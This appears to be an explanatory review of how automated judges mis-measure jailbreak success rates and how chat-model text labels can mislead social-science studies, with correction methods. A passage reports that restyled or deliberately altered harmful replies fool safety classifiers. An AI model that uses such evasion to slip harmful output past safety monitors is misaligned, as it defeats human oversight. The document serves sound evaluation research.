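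The classifier's recall of 0.974 in Gao's test depends heavily on the mix of replies. It answered "no" to 281 of them, and 7 of those (2.5%) were harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,040 replies from two Llama models, of which a human annotator had counted only 48 as successes. It answered "no" to 1,007 of these replies, and 21 of those (2.1%) were harmful. Its precision was 82%, also about the same as in Gao's test. Its verdicts were therefore roughly as reliable in both tests, but recall fell from 97% to 56% because successes were so rare that a small error rate among the many "no" verdicts missed a large share of them. Multiplying the reported success rate by precision would have lowered it from 3.2% to 2.6%, further from the true rate of 4.6%.

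### Comparing two models

Wan and colleagues found that the choice of judge can change which of two models looks safer, because a judge may make different errors on each model. Their annotator's labels gave nearly equal success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look less safe.

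The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the annotator had counted as successes, and 14 of these 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator had not counted, mostly refusals that mentioned a dangerous subject. One person labelled the replies using one written standard, so another annotator might have counted some differently. The difference between the classifier's scores for the models could also be due to chance after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

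Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the general problem that a judge only approximates the standard by which researchers want to measure an attack's success. Suppose two models each give harmful replies to 20% of requests, and a judge catches 95% of the harmful replies from both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless replies and 15% of the second's, it will report success rates of 20.6% and 31%. A significance test would confirm that the reported rates differ, even though the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

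Attack success rates should also be compared over the same number of attempts. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore object to comparing a success rate from one attempt with a rate that counts any success among many attempts.

### Replies that a judge has already flagged

The most pessimistic results come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took 100 HarmBench requests, tried five methods of attack on four open-weight models and scored the replies with StrongREJECT's small open grader. People then labelled only replies that the grader had scored above 0.5. Of 6,642 labelled replies, people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the grader's positive verdicts were wrong. (The paper gives these percentages the wrong way round.)

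This seems at first to conflict with the grader's good results in its developers' own test. StrongREJECT also applies a stricter standard, because it looks for useful information. The people who labelled these replies counted any partial compliance as harmful, even if the information was wrong.

A likely reason is that harmful replies were very rare before the selection. One attack makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request, and nearly all fail. If 200 of 100,000 replies are harmful, a judge that catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 0.65% of the harmless ones has a precision of only 22%, though it would score very well on a balanced test set.

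Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other open judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy is given as 57% in the text but 53% in a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

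A different threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama model's replies, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had rejected, so these figures can't show how many harmful replies a judge misses in a whole test. Accuracy would be much higher on an ordinary mix of replies, because this sample leaves out the obvious refusals and every harmless reply in it had already misled StrongREJECT.

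A judge can still have high overall accuracy and report a badly wrong success rate. Suppose a test produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that the judge always recognises. Of the other 100, 22 are harmful, and the judge is right on only 55% of these 100. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but it flags 12 harmful replies and 35 harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2.2%. The gap is large because a success rate counts only flagged replies, and these come from the kind of reply on which judges did so badly.

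False alarms favour attacks that make many attempts, because a test usually counts a request as answered if the judge flags any of the replies. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, a model that refuses 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of being counted as having answered. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack that makes thousands of attempts had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

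They also found that replies did not become more harmful as the attacks were refined. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the selection had already removed most of the early refusals.

### Unanimous and wrong

It would be convenient if agreement among several judges could replace human labels. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a score based on entropy. If p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful,

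agreement = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when all four judges give the same verdict, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average agreement score was close to 1 even though the judges were usually wrong. When three judges had all misjudged a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Averaging the judges' scores also did not bring them clearly closer to the human ratings.

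These are shared errors, like those Kohli found among nine judges of language inference. The judges may all react to the same surface features, such as an eager tone in a reply that contains nothing useful.

Agreement between judges is better evidence when the reply is easy to score. Wan and colleagues had eight judges and filters score their 1,040 replies, and all eight rejected 918 of them. By the annotator's labels, at most three of those rejections were wrong, because Llama Guard 3, one of the eight, missed only three successful attacks in total. But 39 of the 48 successful attacks were among the 112 replies on which the eight disagreed. The eight therefore agreed mostly on refusals that any one of them would have recognised.

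### Style and deliberate manipulation

A model's writing style can change its safety score. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them unsafe, in three ordinary styles. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the automatic judges' verdicts agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. But in one style, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the unsafe replies, up from 12% before the rewrite.

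| Judge | Unsafe replies missed, original | Unsafe replies missed, rewritten | Safe replies flagged, original | Safe replies flagged, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Another style made almost no difference, and slightly improved accuracy for most judges. There were only 50 unsafe replies, so the classifier's rise amounts to 12 more misses, and the smaller changes could be chance. Still, a model that naturally writes in the style that increased misses would look safer than it is, even if nobody meant to mislead the judge.

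Gao deliberately altered replies that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful content in place. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the chat models' verdicts but only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. An attack that used the classifier's own weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful. Open weights make the classifier a stable standard for comparison, but they also let anyone calculate how to defeat it. HarmBench's rule against tuning on the classifier depends on voluntary compliance.

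### Better results on other data

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much higher accuracy for some of the same judges. On 400 replies that three people had labelled, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT's prompt 89.5%. The margin of error is about three points, so these two are effectively tied. The best of the six judges was JADES, with 92.3%. It breaks the request into sub-questions, scores the answer to each and combines the weighted scores.

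The first set contains refusals, which are easy to judge, but a second set of 330 replies has none. On the second set, JADES was right 95.2% of the time and StrongREJECT 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier came third. Labelling every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time, because only 73 were successes. Leaving out refusals is therefore not enough to reduce good judges to chance accuracy. The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* more likely come from selecting replies that had already passed one judge, or from the unusual text that some of its attacks produce. Neither study separates these causes.

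Mu's two datasets are in English, and each comes from the developers of one of the judges, which gives that judge an advantage. JADES came first on both datasets, though only the first comes from its developers.

### Remedies and their measured effect

Breaking the judge's task into parts seems to help. Mu used the same open-weight Qwen model to run JADES, which does this, and a simpler judge, which gives a single overall verdict. On the first dataset, JADES had an F1 score of 92.5% and the simpler judge 81.2%.

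Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies per request before concluding that a model has given in. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, as in their data as a whole, and the flags are independent, then the chance that at least one of k flagged replies is harmful is

1 − 0.78ᵏ

or 22% for one reply, 71% for five and 92% for ten. Real flags are less independent than this, because a judge that misunderstands a request may misjudge every reply to it. The number needed also varied with the attack and was highest for the one that makes thousands of attempts.

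Their second remedy is to test only on requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests, a set they call ReliableBench, raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. They chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may be luck that would not carry over to new replies. A 30% error rate is also still high, and dropping requests that are hard to judge leaves those kinds of harm untested. They also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 replies that at most one of the four judges got right, for developers of new judges.

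Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on safety testing and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others used the standard that came with an existing dataset, classifier or prompt. The cutoff for counting a reply as a success also affects the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting every reply that scored at least 3 gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only those that scored 5 gave 1.3% from the same scores. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state the standard, the judge's version and prompt, and the cutoff, and repeat important comparisons with a second judge.

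They and Gao recommend checking the judge against human labels from the test itself. A sample of 200 flagged replies would estimate a precision of 80% to within about six points. Recall is harder to estimate reliably because, if 2% of the unflagged replies are harmful, a sample of 200 would contain only about four harmful ones.

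## Open chat models as annotators in social science

Social scientists often need labels for more texts than people can read, for example to find out whether hateful posts became more common after an election. Many now have a chat model label the texts and use its labels in a statistical test. The labels are good enough if the test leads to the same conclusion as it would with human labels, but high agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that.

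### How often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks, including stance, hate speech and misinformation, from 21 published social science studies. They used 16 open-weight models (four from the Llama 3 family, five Qwen2.5, four Qwen3 and three Gemma 3) and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With five to seven prompts per task, the 18 models produced 13 million labels.

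The researchers then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One task, for example, sorts sentences from British party manifestos into economically left-wing and right-wing, and a hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with a model's labels, and compared the results at the usual 5% significance level. A model's labels could produce a difference that the human labels don't show, miss one that they do show, or reverse its direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

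risk = (false effects + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

| Labels from | Overall risk | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.2% | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 31.5% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 4.3% |
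| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The best open models did practically as well as GPT-4o. Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but they found false ones about as often as the smallest models did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, had nearly the same rate of false effects as the 1-billion-parameter version. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

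The risk varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology, factuality and the framing of an issue. It was no lower for tasks on which people agreed closely.

Some of these errors are minor. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a missed effect, although the two results are nearly the same. False effects were most common, at close to 70%, where the human labels fell just short of significance, but errors also occurred far from the threshold. The researchers treated the human labels as correct after removing texts on which people disagreed, so they may have over- or underestimated the risk. They also limited answers to 20 tokens, which is too short for reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do better.

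### Choosing the model and the prompt

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, false effects were still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses.

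These figures are high partly because there were so many combinations to choose from. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false effect, at least one would produce one 99% of the time. The figures show how easily a researcher could cherry-pick a false effect. The 31% to 50% in the overall column is the better guide for an honest researcher who picks one combination. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing any results and reporting all of them.

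No style of prompt did much to prevent wrong conclusions. In a regression that predicted which conclusions would be wrong, the use of examples and the amount of detail in the prompt together accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation, compared with 7.7% for the labels' accuracy and 20.8% for the task. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the total variation, so it's hard to tell in advance which conclusions will be wrong. A better prompt may still help by making the labels more accurate, a benefit included under accuracy in this regression.

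### Why accurate labels can mislead

On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. The risk depends on whether the errors are related to the thing under study. If they are, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns, even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result by any amount.

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 100 posts in each group are hateful. In group A, where people use coded language, the model misses 50 hateful posts and makes no other mistakes. In group B, where people swear a lot, it finds all 100 but also flags 50 harmless posts. The model labels 95% of posts correctly in both groups, but its labels put the rate of hate speech at 5% in A and 15% in B. The whole difference comes from the model's errors, as in the comparisons of attack success rates.

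Errors unrelated to the groups usually shrink real differences instead. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes these random errors, which weaken the associations a study finds, from systematic errors, which push the results in one direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that the size and direction of the bias can also differ between models, because each model makes different errors. Switching models may therefore replace one bias with another.

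### Open models, crowd workers and proprietary models

Interest in chat models as annotators grew after *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023). Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2023) extended that comparison to open models in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*. Their 11 tasks used tweets and news articles, and one was to classify tweets as for, against or neutral about repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. They measured accuracy against labels from trained political science students, using only texts on which the students agreed.

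GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk on all 11 tasks. Llama 2 70B, the open model that beat the workers on the most tasks, did so on nine and beat GPT-3.5 on five. The 13-billion-parameter version beat the workers on six. Accuracy also depended on the models' settings. Lowering the temperature of a model based on the first LLaMA from 0.9 to 0.2 raised its accuracy on the stance task from 53.7% to 70.7%.

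Open models have since improved at detecting abuse. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three that fit on a single consumer graphics card: gpt-oss-20b, a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron from Nvidia and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. They compared these models with GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky, using its definitions of rude, intolerant and threatening posts. None of the models had extra training for the task.

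On posts where Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers all agreed, the open models' recall ranged from 81% to 97% and the proprietary models' from 72% to 98%. Specificity, the share of negatives left unflagged, was 91% to 100% for the open models and 93% to 99% for the proprietary ones. Every model rarely flagged harmless posts as intolerant or threatening, but all except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b missed noticeably more of these violations than of rude posts.

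Microsoft's content filter affected the comparison by blocking many posts before they reached the proprietary models, including 324 sent to GPT-4o in the test of threats. Chou and colleagues counted each block as a "yes", so some of the proprietary models' results come from the filter. Leaving out posts on which people disagreed also made the task easier for every model.

As with guard models, precision would be low for a very rare target. The researchers sampled 4.3 million English posts, of which Bluesky's moderators had labelled 33 as threats. A model with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 43,000 of them. The moderators surely missed some threats, but far too few to make most of the flags correct.

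### When to train a small classifier

A researcher who has some human labels can use them to train a small classifier, such as a BERT model, which is far smaller than most chat models. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, found that such classifiers beat GPT-4 and Claude Opus, prompted without examples, on all four of their tasks, which included classifying stances on a US Supreme Court nominee and emotions in German political texts. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found more mixed results across 32 datasets in eight languages. Training on a few examples beat prompting on three of four kinds of task, but prompting was better for sentiment, which chat models presumably handle well without help.

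The number of labels a small classifier needs to overtake a general model depends heavily on the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compared the small classifier DeBERTa with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option the user supplies and needs no training examples. DeBERTa overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labels. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on a dataset of user requests with 64 categories, and it never clearly overtook Jev on one with 150 categories. With 250 labels and 150 categories, a classifier has fewer than two training examples per category on average, while a general model can use the categories' names.

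A small classifier trained on a few hundred labels is most likely to be a better choice than a prompted chat model when there are only a few categories, each has plenty of examples, and the researcher's definition differs from the everyday meaning of the words. The classifier is also cheap to run on millions of texts. A prompted chat model makes more sense when there are many categories, or when the definitions are still changing and a classifier would need new labels each time.

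Researchers can also train the open chat model itself. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend using about 250 labels for training and setting aside about 250 more for testing. In tests by Iqbal and colleagues, the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B with a small set of added trained weights needed at most 100 labels to overtake Jev on two of five datasets and at most 2,500 on the other three, although its lead on the dataset with 150 categories was marginal. Putting examples in the prompt is less dependable. It improved the older LLaMA model on 4 of the 11 political tasks and made it worse on 7. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of offensive language in Danish, likewise reports that adding examples to the prompts of trained models brought less consistent gains than training alone.

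### Correcting a share with two error rates

A sample of human labels can correct any model's count of the posts in a category. Suppose a model flags 12% of a very large collection of posts as hateful. People label 500 randomly chosen posts from the collection and find 45 hateful ones. The model flagged 36 of these 45, so its recall is 0.80. It left 432 of the other 455 unflagged, so its specificity is 0.95.

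The true share follows from the equation that Jain and colleagues used for feedback on student programs, here written with recall and specificity:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In this example, the estimate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Multiplying the flagged share by precision alone, as Gao suggests for attack success rates, would give 7.3%.

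Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The estimator is sensitive to small errors in specificity. With 455 negatives, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97, and that difference alone raises the estimate from 6.8% to 11.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval to report with the estimate, and a way to allocate the human labels that narrows the interval.

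The formula can return a negative share if the model flags fewer texts than its estimated false-alarm rate predicts. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares fell below zero. Dividing by a small number makes the estimate unstable here too, and the divisor is zero for a model that flags texts at random.

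Comparing groups requires separate error rates for each. In the earlier example, recall was 50% in group A and 100% in group B, while specificity was 100% in A and 94.4% in B. With these rates, the formula correctly returns 10% for both groups. With the pooled rates of 75% and 97.2%, it returns 3.1% for A and 16.9% for B, a larger false difference than without correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

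*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a more direct method, which uses the human-labelled sample to measure how far the model's labels push the result off and then subtracts that amount. For a share or an average, the estimator is

estimate = (average model label, whole collection) + (average of human label − model label, sample)

In the same 500 posts, people found 45 hateful ones and the model flagged 59, 36 correctly and 23 wrongly. The correction is (45 − 59) / 500, or −2.8 points, so the estimate is 12% − 2.8%, or 9.2%. Strictly, the first average should leave out the sampled posts, but this makes no difference in a very large collection. The method assumes that the labelled posts are a random sample, but not that the model is accurate. If people labelled only the posts that looked doubtful, the correction would be wrong unless it accounted for each post's chance of being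 chosen.

When the model is poor, the correction can be so noisy that the human labels alone would do better. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ that combines the two:

estimate = λ · (prediction-powered estimate) + (1 − λ) · (human labels alone)

The software sets λ to make the result as precise as possible, and λ approaches zero when the model's labels carry no useful information. In this example, the best λ is about 0.59. The table compares the methods on the same 500 labels, with approximate 95% margins of error.

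| Method | Estimated share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Two-error formula | 9.3% | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.2% | ±2.2 points |
| The same, with the best λ | 9.1% | ±1.9 points |

The two-error formula does worse here than ignoring the model, but a researcher can reuse the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that one labelled sample can serve for several evaluated models if the judge's recall and specificity are the same for each, while PPI++ needs new labels for every model.

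Similar corrections exist for regressions, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* demonstrates two software packages for them, ppi_py and dsl. Baumann and colleagues tested two such methods. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out significant. One of the methods reduced this to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections made the tests more conservative, and the rate of missed or reversed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points.

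On average, they got the best results by discarding the model's labels and analysing 1,000 human labels alone, which lowered the overall risk to about 20%. This may not carry over to much larger collections. The test included datasets in which the human-labelled sample made up as much as 70% of all texts, and a sample that large tends to give the same answer as the full set of human labels. In a collection of a million texts, 1,000 labels would miss many small differences that a full set would reveal.

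### The limit on savings

The best λ made 500 human labels about as informative as 900 would be without the model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how large this gain can be. For yes/no labels, the human labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the model's. In the example ρ² is 0.44, which gives a factor of 1.8. Labelling more texts with the model can't raise this ceiling. To make 500 labels worth 5,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

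Their main result concerns judges that grade new models. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. High agreement doesn't help by itself, because a judge that approves every answer from a good model is usually right but provides no information.

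The proof covers methods that give an unbiased estimate, use yes/no verdicts and choose the texts for human labelling uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor of two also holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities, under a similar condition. In their tests with yes/no verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far below two.

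A judge can save more human labelling if judging is easier than answering, or if developers have enough data to train a specialist judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum saving from prediction-powered inference rises to a factor of four. Better choices of which texts to have humans label may also help, although sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely raised the saving above a factor of two in tests of leading models.

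The same mathematics applies to labelling texts, with the share of the more common label replacing the evaluated model's score. The factor of two therefore holds whenever the annotator makes at least as many errors as there are texts with the rarer label. The model in the hate speech example did slightly better, with 32 errors on a sample containing 45 hateful posts. For threats on Bluesky, a model with 99% specificity would make about 43,000 errors when there are perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred threats to find, and its labels would save almost no human work in estimating how common threats are.
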